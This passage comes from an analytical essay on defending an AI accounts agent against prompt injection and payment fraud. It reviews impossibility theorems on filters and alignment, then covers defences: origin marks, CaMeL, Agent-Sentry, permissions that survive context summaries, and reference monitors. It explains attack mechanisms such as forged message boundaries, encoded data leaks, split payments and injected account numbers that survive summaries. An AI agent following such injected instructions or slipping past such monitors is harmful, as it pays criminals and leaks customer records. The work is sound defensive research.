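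The last part is the argument that finite training can't guarantee correct behaviour on every input. The same meaning can be worded in infinitely many ways, or at least astronomically many, so the training set always lacks some wording *u*\*.

The proof then concludes that the property fails for *u*\*, which doesn't follow. An agent that refuses every payment is a counterexample. Its attention layers can still process the mail, but the wording never changes its decisions. The theorem doesn't exclude this agent for being useless. A developer may also have a guarantee that doesn't rest on training examples, as Edelman and colleagues do for their hand-built network.

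In their discussion, Pant and colleagues claim only that no mechanism inside the shared pathway can guarantee the property. Models without that guarantee can still refuse harmful requests, as both models did every time in an experiment with five kinds of injection. The length and tone of the replies changed, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't strictly violate the property.

Even a real violation may be harmless, because the equation requires the probabilities to be exactly equal. An agent violates it by making a forged payment one time in a million under one wording and two times in a million under another. Under additional assumptions, Pant and colleagues show that a difference in the relevant activations almost always changes the output probabilities, but the change could be this small.

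The property also has little to do with false authority, because it compares two untrusted texts with the same meaning, never an untrusted text with a trusted one. An agent that obeyed every outsider's payment request, however it was worded, would satisfy the property and still fall for case A. In case B, an agent that accepted the criminal's account number in every wording would also satisfy it.

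### Do special tokens count as enforced separation?

Pant and colleagues exempt from their impossibility result models in which every token carries a mark of its origin that users can't write and that persists through all the layers. They don't count special tokens as such marks, arguing that attackers can forge them, but that argument doesn't apply to modern chat formats.

Special tokens meet only part of the exemption, because they mark where a message begins rather than every token in it, and later layers need not preserve or use this information. But Pant and colleagues exempt ASIDE, which gives instructions and data different embeddings starting at the first layer, even though later layers could learn to ignore that difference too. If an unforgeable mark at the input is enough, special tokens have a good claim to the same exemption, since a single attention layer can copy the latest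 role to every token in the message. If the model must also be unable to ignore the mark, ASIDE probably doesn't qualify either.

### Filters in front of the model

A company could leave the model alone and rewrite dangerous inputs before they reach it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit on filters of this kind. They give each input *x* a harm score *f*(*x*), which changes smoothly with the input, and call the input safe if its score is below a threshold τ. The filter turns *x* into *D*(*x*). They prove that a filter can't do all of the following:

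- turn similar inputs into similar outputs, which makes it continuous
- leave every safe input unchanged
- bring the score of every input below the threshold.

The proof is easy to follow in one dimension. Let the inputs be the numbers from 0 to 1, with *f*(*x*) = *x* and a threshold of 0.5. The filter leaves 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged because they are all safe. These numbers approach 0.5, and the filter is continuous, so their filtered versions must approach *D*(0.5). The filtered versions are the same numbers, so *D*(0.5) = 0.5. This input still scores 0.5 after filtering, which is not below the threshold, so the filter has failed to make it safe.

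The general proof uses the same idea. If a continuous filter leaves a sequence of inputs unchanged, it also leaves their limit unchanged. The unchanged inputs therefore include some on the edge of the safe region. This edge exists whenever some inputs are safe, others are unsafe, and the space of inputs is connected.

This failure can be limited to a single input. Suppose the filter leaves inputs up to 0.5 unchanged and replaces any larger *x* with 1 − *x*. This filter is continuous and makes every input above 0.5 safe, leaving only 0.5 itself at the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the failure is harmless if the model's behaviour at the threshold is harmless, for example a polite refusal.

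To show that a whole region stays unsafe, they need a further condition. Let *z* be an input on the edge that the filter leaves unchanged, and let *d* be the distance from *x* to *z*. If the filter increases distances by at most a factor of *K*, then *D*(*x*) is within *Kd* of *z*, so the filter moves *x* by at most (*K* + 1)*d*. If the score changes by at most ℓ for each unit that the filter moves an input, then

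*f*(*D*(*x*)) ≥ *f*(*x*) − ℓ(*K* + 1)*d*

An input therefore stays unsafe if its score exceeds the threshold by more than ℓ(*K* + 1)*d*. In the one-dimensional example, ℓ is 1 for any filter that changes anything, and no input meets the condition. The condition requires the score to rise steeply towards the unsafe inputs but change slowly in the directions the filter moves them. It would be much harder to meet for a filter that moves inputs in the direction that lowers the score fastest.

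Bhatt and colleagues tested the condition on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They arranged prompts on a grid by how indirectly each asked for harmful content and how much authority it invoked. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. Their main test used a filter that changes nothing, so all 66 stayed unsafe. Another filter moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that would have lowered their scores. The formula predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and they did, along with most of the others. A third filter, which could move prompts up to eight grid steps, left no cells unsafe. It wasn't continuous, so the theorem didn't apply to it.

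Continuity is an unrealistic requirement for the filters a company would use. In the one-dimensional example, a filter that leaves everything below 0.5 unchanged and maps everything else to 0 is complete. A host does much the same when it replaces a suspicious e-mail with a blank message. In practice, the hard part is identifying the dangerous e-mails, which the theorem doesn't address.

Bhatt and colleagues also prove a result for finite sets of inputs, which doesn't assume continuity. Suppose a filter leaves safe inputs unchanged and never turns two different inputs into the same one. If it turned an unsafe input *u* into a safe input *v*, then *u* and *v* would both become *v*, because the filter leaves *v* unchanged. That contradicts the second assumption, so such a filter can't make any unsafe input safe. The result doesn't apply to a filter that merges inputs, for example by replacing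 every attack with the same blank message. The model then can't recover the original input, so the host has to log attacks before filtering them, which most companies could accept.

According to the paper, its theorems don't rule out safety through training, changes to the model's architecture, output filters or human review. An appendix also covers small changes to the model. If fine-tuning changes no score by more than ε, an input that scored more than ε above the threshold stays unsafe. This is true but has little bearing on adversarial training, which is meant to make large changes and did so when Edelman and colleagues retrained Qwen3.5-27B.

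Another appendix compares how many steps an attacker needs with how many checks a defender needs. If each step of an attack raises the harm score by at least δ, on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker needs at most 1/δ steps. A defender who checks every cell of a grid with *N* divisions in each of *d* dimensions needs *N*ᵈ checks. But the attacker's bound depends on every step raising the score, which a good defence would prevent. Bhatt and colleagues also concede that a defence that generalises may not need to check every cell.

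A computer has verified about 360 theorems from this work, so the conclusions very probably follow from the assumptions, but the assumptions may still not fit the accounts agent. They can't fit in case B, because a score that depends only on the text would be the same for the criminal's notice and an identical one sent by the supplier.

### Bad behaviour that retraining makes rare

Retraining may make a behaviour rare without eliminating it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions a suitable prompt can then bring it back. They give every sentence a score from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and treat the model's probability distribution over texts as a mixture:

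*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

*P*₋ is the badly behaved part and *P*₊ the well-behaved part. The weight α is the share of the bad part before the model has read a prompt, and it has to be above zero. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- After any prompt, the average score of the bad part is at most γ, a negative number.
- In text drawn from the bad part, each new sentence raises the logarithm of *P*₋/*P*₊ by more than β on average, where β is a positive number.

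Then for every ε above zero, some prompt of

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences brings the model's average score below γ + ε.

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which part of the model is writing. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the bad part after a prompt *s* are

[α / (1 − α)] × [*P*₋(*s*) / *P*₊(*s*)]

The logarithm of the second ratio grows by more than β per sentence on average, so at least one prompt of *n* sentences must make the ratio larger than *e*^(β*n*). However small α is, some long enough prompt makes the ratio large enough to offset it, and the whole model then behaves almost like its bad part.

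For two behaviours in Meta's LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and that β is between 5 and 20. With the values least favourable to the attacker (30 and 5) and ε at 0.1, the formula gives an attack length of seven sentences. Retraining that made α a thousand times smaller would add only about 1.4 sentences. Generating *n* replies and choosing the best-behaved one adds log(*n*)/β sentences. A protective system prompt helps more, because the length of the attack the theorem guarantees grows roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length.

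The researchers tested this on Llama 2 13B Chat. They couldn't extract the model's bad part, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and prompted the original with the copy's text. The original's behaviour deteriorated within a few sentences. This supports the mechanism, at least in an older model. It also shows that the formula gives the length of a successful prompt but leaves out the work of finding one, since an attacker who can't sample from the bad part needs a good substitute for it.

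It is harder to tell whether a retrained model meets the assumptions. Any model can be split into two parts, but the parts may not stay as different as the theorem requires. Suppose developers train the model on many conversations in which it refuses a long malicious prompt. If the well-behaved part also learns to predict such prompts, they are no longer strong evidence for the bad part. The ratio *P*₋(*s*)/*P*₊(*s*) then stops growing, and the theorem no longer applies.

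Wolf and colleagues found a hint that training can have the opposite effect. Their estimate of β was about five times higher for Meta's chat model, which was trained with human feedback, than for the model before that training. They conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with a prompt.

The framework fits jailbreaks better than the two frauds, because it scores a sentence without regard to who asked for it. Whether "I have paid the invoice" is good or bad depends on whether the clerk or an outsider requested the payment. The paper also sets aside methods that alter a model's activations while it runs, and recommends them as a way forward. But a model with altered activations still assigns probabilities to texts, so the theorem would apply to it if it met the same assumptions.

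### Filters on what the model writes

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies filters that check a model's output for forbidden content. The attacker in this paper is the user, who wants the model to produce that content.

Glukhov and colleagues base their first argument on Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A filter therefore can't always tell whether a program written by the model is malicious. The theorem is about computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones.

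Their second theorem covers outputs of limited length. They assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, such as encryption, and that the filter doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse. They also require the filter to forbid the transformed version of any forbidden text, since the user could recover the original. They conclude that the filter must permit either every output or none.

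To see why, suppose the filter permits text *p* and forbids text *q*. A user could ask the model to apply a transformation to its output that swaps *p* and *q* and leaves all other texts unchanged. The model would then write *p* in place of *q*, and the user would turn it back into *q*. To block *q*, the filter would have to forbid *p* as well, which contradicts the assumption.

This proof assumes the filter sees only the output. Glukhov and colleagues say it doesn't cover filters that also read the user's request, and that they didn't consider methods based on the model's internal representations. They also describe a weaker but more general problem, in which the user gets harmless pieces from separate conversations and assembles them into something forbidden.

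The theorem doesn't stop the accounts agent's host from controlling payments, because a payment goes through only if the host recognises a tool call in the right format, and an encrypted call would do nothing. The theorem matters more for leaks. An outsider who tricks the agent into sending encoded customer records can decode them, but a filter that checks only the outgoing text may not recognise them. Harmless pieces can also add up to a harmful action. For example, a limit of $10,000 per payment won't prevent ten payments of $9,000 unless the host keeps a running total.

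None of this limits what retraining can achieve, because a model that learned to refuse suspicious transformations would no longer meet the theorem's assumption. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat censorship as a security problem and use access controls, which restrict who can make a tool act.

### Claims that the agent can't verify

A later paper, *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), comes closer to case B. It argues that no fixed policy can prevent all attacks that rely on false context without also blocking some legitimate requests. The proof considers an agent that can verify only some of the claims it reads, and two situations that it can't tell apart even after its checks. This result is the special case of the previous section's limit where the total variation distance is zero, so it also applies to retrained models.

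The paper notes that its theorem doesn't establish whether such a pair of situations always exists, because that depends on what the agent can verify. The paper predicts that this ambiguity will be more common as agents become fully autonomous.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that an agent can meet the paper's definition of security however its model behaves, even if the model confuses every speaker. To achieve this, the host must permanently withdraw every tool that an injection could misuse as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. The proof covers injections that each ask for one tool call, on a schedule fixed in advance. It doesn't cover a tool whose reply depends on the call, or a model that inspects a secret to decide when to obey. The guarantee would also make the accounts agent much less useful, because it could no longer change bank details once it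 opened the inbox.

### What each result covers

| Result | Retraining | Activation monitoring | Forged sources | Abused genuine sources | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pant and colleagues | Finite examples alone can't guarantee the property | Can't identify the source perfectly, if representations overlap | Not directly, since the property concerns rewordings | No | Defined, but not calculated |
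| Bhatt and colleagues | Only small changes to the model | No | Only continuous filters that rewrite inputs | No | At most 1/δ steps, if every step gains δ |
| Wolf and colleagues | Yes, if the retrained model still meets the assumptions | No | Not directly, since scores ignore who asked | No | Length of the prompt, not the search for it |
| Glukhov and colleagues | No | No | No, the attacker is the user | No | Not calculated |
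| *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* | Yes | Yes, if the monitor has no outside evidence | Not if the markers are genuine | Yes, if the agent can't verify the difference | Depends on how hard the false situation is to create |

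## Origin marks and checks the attacker cannot write

The host already records which channel each piece of text came through, and an outsider can't change that record by writing a better forgery. Withdrawing every risky tool once the agent opens its inbox is a crude way to use this record. Most hosts pass it to the model only through the special tokens around each message, which the model may ignore. Some researchers have therefore attached the origin to every token. Others have ordinary software outside the model use the origin to decide which actions to allow.

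### A mark on every token

A model normally converts a token to the same list of numbers, called its embedding, whoever wrote it. In 2024, Wu and colleagues instead added a different learned offset for each role, and in 2025 Zverev and colleagues transformed the embeddings of data. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, combine such an offset with a change to the model's attention. The host gives every token one of four origin levels:

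- 0 for the operator's system prompt
- 1 for the model's own earlier output
- 2 for the user's input and other content the host permits
- 3 for outside text the host doesn't trust.

A token *t* with level *r* enters the model as

E(*t*) + α*e*ᵣ

where E(*t*) is its usual embedding, *e*ᵣ is the learned offset for its level, and α is a learned number that keeps the offset from fading during training. The levels also affect attention in every layer. When token *i* looks back at token *j*, the usual attention score gets an extra term that depends only on their levels:

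score(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d* + *B*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

Here *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ are lists of *d* numbers that the model computes from the two tokens. Before the last stage of training, the researchers set *B* to a large negative number wherever the user's or the model's tokens attend to level-3 text, and to zero everywhere else. A value of −10, for example, would make an outside token's weight about 22,000 times smaller relative to the others. The model then hardly uses outside text, whatever it contains.

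Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models this way. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models to resist injections without using the origin marks. The table shows attack success rates for LLaMA-3-8B. In the last two tests, a search program with full access to the model's weights optimised the attack.

| Test | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning with origin marks |
|---|---|---|---|
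| Held-out examples like the training data | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| PI-Attack | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| DataSentinel's examples | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Math-Tutor | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GCG, optimised | 50.7% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| NeuExe, optimised | 48.4% | 19.7% | 1.6% |

Fine-tuning alone accounted for most of the improvement in nearly every row. The marks helped most against NeuExe and, on another model (Mistral-7B), against PI-Attack, where they cut the success rate from 17.8% to 0.03%.

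When the researchers switched off the attention term in the finished LLaMA model, attacks succeeded 68% to 90% of the time, more often than against the original model. The offsets were still in place, so they alone weren't protecting the model. The model had apparently come to depend on not reading level-3 text and had learned little about resisting it.

That is a problem for an agent whose job is to read outside text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their design suppresses honest level-3 content as thoroughly as an injection. In their training data, only the injected passage was level 3 and the document around it was level 2, so the problem didn't arise. To label a real e-mail that way, a host would have to know which sentences the attacker wrote. The researchers found that the model's general replies stayed about as good as before, but that doesn't show whether it can still use an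 untrusted document.

If the accounts agent's host gave all supplier mail level 3, the agent would struggle to read an invoice. If it gave the mail level 2, the outsider's e-mail in case A would have the same mark as the clerk's request, and the model would again have to judge by wording and special tokens. The host would need a fifth level for text that may supply facts but not give orders, and the model would need training on what that level means. Zhang and colleagues say their design can support more levels, but they tested only four.

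They report no test with forged message boundaries, the attack that matters most in case A. But the design should in principle handle them well, because a fake user marker inside an e-mail would have the e-mail's level, so the model wouldn't need to search back for the last genuine marker.

### Separate input streams

Su and colleagues replace the single sequence with a table that has one column for each role. At each step, their model reads the next token from each input column and writes a token in each output column, using everything in the rows above. Each column has its own learned offset and its own count of positions. A forged user marker in a document column would just be more text in that column.

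The security tests used two small models trained on about 48,000 ordinary instructions with no attacks among them. For comparison, other copies were trained on the same data in a single sequence. On a set of injections from the StruQ project, separate columns lowered the attack success rate from 76% to 42% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 42% for Qwen3-4B. On Gandalf, in which the attacker tries to extract a password, attacks still succeeded about 96% of the time against both.

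One of the StruQ attacks is close to a forged boundary. It uses the application's own template to fake a finished answer, then adds a new instruction as if the next turn had begun. But the 42% figure combines this attack with simpler ones, so it doesn't show how well separate columns resist the forgery. The tests also used only three columns, for the system prompt, the user and the model, and put the attack in the user's column. Case A would need a fourth column for tool output.

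Even so, a drop of more than 33 percentage points without any training on attacks suggests that a clearer mark of origin helps. The remaining 42% is unsurprising, because the model can still read every column and nobody had trained it to disobey instructions in any of them. Su and colleagues propose one-way connections between columns as future work.

### CaMeL

When origin marks are inside the model, the model still decides what to do about them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which gives part of that decision to ordinary software. CaMeL uses two language models, one to plan and one to read untrusted text (Tallam and Miller, *Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). Suppose the clerk asks the accounts agent to update the company's records from today's supplier notices.

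1. The planning model reads the clerk's request and writes a short program. The program opens the notices, gets the supplier's name and account number from each, and updates the supplier's record.
2. The software runs the program and passes each notice to the second model, which has to return a name and an account number in a fixed format.
3. The software labels each value with its source and with who may receive it. Anything computed from a labelled value inherits the label.
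4. Before every tool call, the software checks the labels against a written policy for that tool.

In case A, the outsider's e-mail asks for a payment, but the program has no payment step, and nothing in the e-mail can add one. The payment wouldn't happen even if the second model mistook the whole e-mail for the clerk's words. This protection works however the attacker words the e-mail, whereas retraining has not yet guaranteed protection against every wording.

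CaMeL depends on correct software and policies, and on a user request that contains no text from an attacker. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, point out that CaMeL trusts the user's first message, so a clerk who pastes in a stranger's text could let an attacker shape the plan. They also note that nobody has verified CaMeL's software with a machine-checked proof. Data can also leak without any forbidden tool call. For example, if a program contacts a website once for every unit of a secret number, the website's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.

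The guarantee is also weaker for the values in the plan than for its steps. If the clerk had asked the agent to pay whatever invoices had come in, the program would have a payment step, but the account numbers would come from the e-mails. Whether the payment went through would then depend on the policy. According to Tallam and Miller, CaMeL by default refuses any tool call that contains untrusted data, even indirectly. That stops case B, but it also blocks every honest supplier's change of bank details. The company could instead let mail from a supplier's own address change that supplier's account number, but then the criminal's notice would pass, because all of its labels would be accurate.

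Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completes 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo under this strict default. They give no figure for the same agent without CaMeL, so CaMeL could be lowering the completion rate by much less than 33 percentage points. They blame many of the failures on treating all untrusted data as equally risky, and propose reserving the full check, with human approval, for irreversible actions such as payments. CaMeL does worse when a task can't be planned in advance. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) reports that it completed 0% of open-ended tasks in the AgentDyn benchmark, in which the next step depends on what the agent has just read. Tallam and Miller also estimate that using two models could add more than ten seconds for ten e-mails.

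### Learning what an agent normally does

Agent-Sentry, built by Sequeira and colleagues, learns from records of an agent's earlier legitimate runs and needs no plan or hand-written policy. It applies up to three checks to each new action. First, a classifier compares the order of the tool calls and the sources of their values with those in the earlier runs. If the result is unclear, the second check allows the action when its sensitive values are already known and come from trusted sources. A language model judges any action still undecided against the user's request.

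On AgentDojo and AgentDyn combined, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs. About one in 18 of those injections still got through, and about one in 20 legitimate runs was blocked. This looks like a good tradeoff compared with CaMeL's record on open-ended tasks, but Agent-Sentry does not guarantee that it will block the next attack.

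Agent-Sentry also relies on weaker evidence of origin than CaMeL, in which software tracks each value from the moment it arrives. Agent-Sentry has the agent report where each value came from, and Sequeira and colleagues say they don't fully trust these reports on their own. An injection that fooled the agent about who was speaking might also lead it to report the wrong source. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey of such records, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found few systems with any reported protection against someone altering the record.

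In case B, changing a supplier's account number after reading its e-mail is normal behaviour for the agent, so the classifier may allow the change without any further check. If the classifier finds the case unclear, the second check won't recognise the new number, and the language model has to decide. It can use only the request and the e-mail, and an honest notice could look the same. Sequeira and colleagues exclude a related problem from their aims, in which a user asks the agent to "pay the bill" when there are several.

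### Permissions after a summary

Another approach is to work out an agent's permissions from the user's request before any tool runs. In Progent, a language model turns the request into a list of allowed tools and values, and separate software enforces the list. This works only if the user wrote the text in the user's message. In long sessions the user often didn't, because hosts shorten the context by having a model summarise the earlier conversation.

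Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic summaries in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The host inserted each one as a user message, so any attacker's text that survived in a summary was then labeled as the user's.

Permissions derived from a session summary can allow payments to an attacker. In one experiment, the user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number as plain data. The host then summarised the session, usually recording both account numbers side by side, and the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When Progent derived the permissions from the summary, they allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model writing them and 59% with another. They never allowed that payment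 when Progent derived them from the user's own words.

The models that wrote the summaries were good at spotting instructions. In a separate test, two recent models kept an injected instruction in 220 summaries and marked it as suspicious in 219 of them. They rarely marked an account number as suspicious when it was written as ordinary data.

CaMeL held up better because it ties permission to individual values. It still completed the attacker's action in 3 of 36 banking sessions after a summary, but in none when the researchers removed the injection from the summary.

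A company could avoid the problem by deriving the permissions only once, at the start of the session, but then the agent can do little beyond the first request. In tests without an attack, the agent completed the user's second task in 7 of 60 sessions with fixed permissions and in 41 of 60 with new permissions for each request.

In Fei and colleagues' solution, the host attaches a cryptographic tag to every user message when it arrives. After summarization, the agent reads the summary, while the permission system reads only the tagged messages, complete and in their original order. If a message is missing, altered or out of place, the agent gets no permissions. An attacker who tampers with stored messages can therefore stop the agent's work but can't widen its permissions.

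In 40 attacked AgentDojo sessions, this protection cut the attacker's successes after a summary from 7 to 0 and raised the user's completed tasks from 9 to 13. Completed tasks rose to 19 when the host also labelled the summary as tool output. Relabelling the summary without the tags stopped all the attacks here too, with 18 tasks completed. But with relabelling alone, the permission system reads only the latest message. In the rent experiment, that message named no payee, so the permissions allowed a payment to anyone.

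With the tags in place, the permissions still allowed a payment to the attacker in 5 of the 40 sessions because the user's request didn't specify the recipient, though the agent didn't make the payment. The clerk creates the same gap by asking the accounts agent to take new bank details from supplier mail. Fei and colleagues prove that the total variation limit still applies to any value the user lets a document supply, unless the host can authenticate the document's source.

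### Leong's monitor

A reference monitor is a program outside the model that checks every action against fixed rules. Leong built one for an agent that can delete files. The monitor lets a stored record into the agent's context only if the record has a valid signature, and lets the agent delete files only within the scope of a permission token.

In the second version of the paper, Leong reports that the monitor rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, replayed or unsigned. The agent never removed a file outside the permitted scope in 1,350 trials, but 750 of those trials were the rejections, which ended before any model ran, so at most 600 could have led to a deletion. Those 600 included 83 attempts to delete something outside the scope. In 34 of these attempts, the path looked permitted but contained a link to somewhere else, and a monitor that compared only the text of the paths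 would have allowed them.

Leong describes this as a test of whether the checks work correctly, not of how well they resist an adaptive attacker. A signature check is a fixed calculation, so it gives the same result for the same bad record every time. The 750 rejections show that the program handles those kinds of record as Leong designed it to. They don't give a success rate for attackers, because an attacker wouldn't keep sending records with bad signatures. A capable one would try to steal the signing key, find a way to delete files that bypasses the monitor, or look for a mistake in the monitor's code. Leong found and fixed one such mistake while testing a separate set of 473 attacks.

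Even when it works perfectly, the monitor can't tell whether anyone has a good reason for a permitted action. A party with a valid permission token got the agent to delete files within the permitted scope in 31 of 42 trials, or 74%. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 85%. The monitor checked whether the token covered those files, and it did.

The criminal in case B is in the same position, because a message from the supplier's mailbox is allowed to change the supplier's account number. Wang and colleagues note that, in general, information can influence an agent's decision without justifying it. A perfect record would show that the new account number came from the supplier's mailbox, but not that the account belongs to the supplier.

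### Three checks for the accounts agent

The company could use signatures, a payment limit and phone calls to protect the accounts agent. The host would have to enforce all of them, so that instructions in an e-mail couldn't make the agent skip one. The amounts below are invented for illustration.

| Check | Case A | Case B | Legitimate work it delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host signs the clerk's requests and pays only what they authorise | Stops it | Doesn't stop it | Payments the clerk described too vaguely |
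| Suppliers sign notices of new bank details | Doesn't stop it | Stops it, if the criminal lacks the key | Notices from suppliers that can't sign |
| New or recently changed accounts get at most $5,000 in total over 30 days | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Larger payments to those accounts |
| Someone phones the supplier before any change of bank details | Doesn't stop it | Stops it, if the criminal can't answer the phone | Every change, until the supplier answers |

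For the first check, the host has to confirm that the signed words authorise this payment, not just that the session contains a valid signature. The clerk did ask the agent to deal with the supplier mail, so a host that looked only for a signed request would find one and let the outsider's payment through. But if the clerk had signed a request to pay every invoice in the inbox, the outsider could send a false invoice and wouldn't need to imitate the clerk.

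The supplier's signature has a similar weakness. Some mail servers sign every outgoing message automatically. Such a signature shows that a message came from the supplier's server, but the criminal's notice came from there too. Many small suppliers won't keep a separate signing key outside the mailbox, so the company would need another way to handle their notices.

The payment limit works even if the agent believes every lie. Suppose the company normally pays the supplier $40,000 a month. After a false change of bank details, the criminal gets at most $5,000 in the first 30 days, and the supplier will probably complain about the missing money before the limit ends. A supplier that really has changed banks must wait for the other $35,000 unless the clerk approves it. In case A, the outsider could collect $5,000 in each of ten new accounts, so the host also needs a limit on the total it pays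 to new accounts.

Phoning the supplier is the only one of these checks that confirms the change with the supplier without requiring the supplier to set anything up first. If suppliers make 40 bank changes a year and each call takes ten minutes, the clerk would spend less than seven hours a year on the phone. The call does nothing about case A in the table, because the outsider requests a payment, not a change to a supplier's record. The company could extend the rule so that someone confirms every first payment to a new account, which would mean asking the clerk when the request is in the clerk's name.

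The checks are more useful together. If suppliers mistakenly confirm 1% of false notices, as in the earlier example, and the limit caps the loss at $5,000, a false notice earns the criminal at most $50 on average during those 30 days. The criminal also has to break into a mailbox first, so the attack may not be worth the effort.

All of this fails if the criminal can choose the phone number the clerk calls. The criminal could use the stolen mailbox to send a new contact number, wait a few weeks and then send the new bank details. If the agent had updated the contact record, the clerk would phone the criminal, who would confirm the change. The host has to keep the numbers for these calls where the agent can't edit them, and someone has to call the old number before replacing it.
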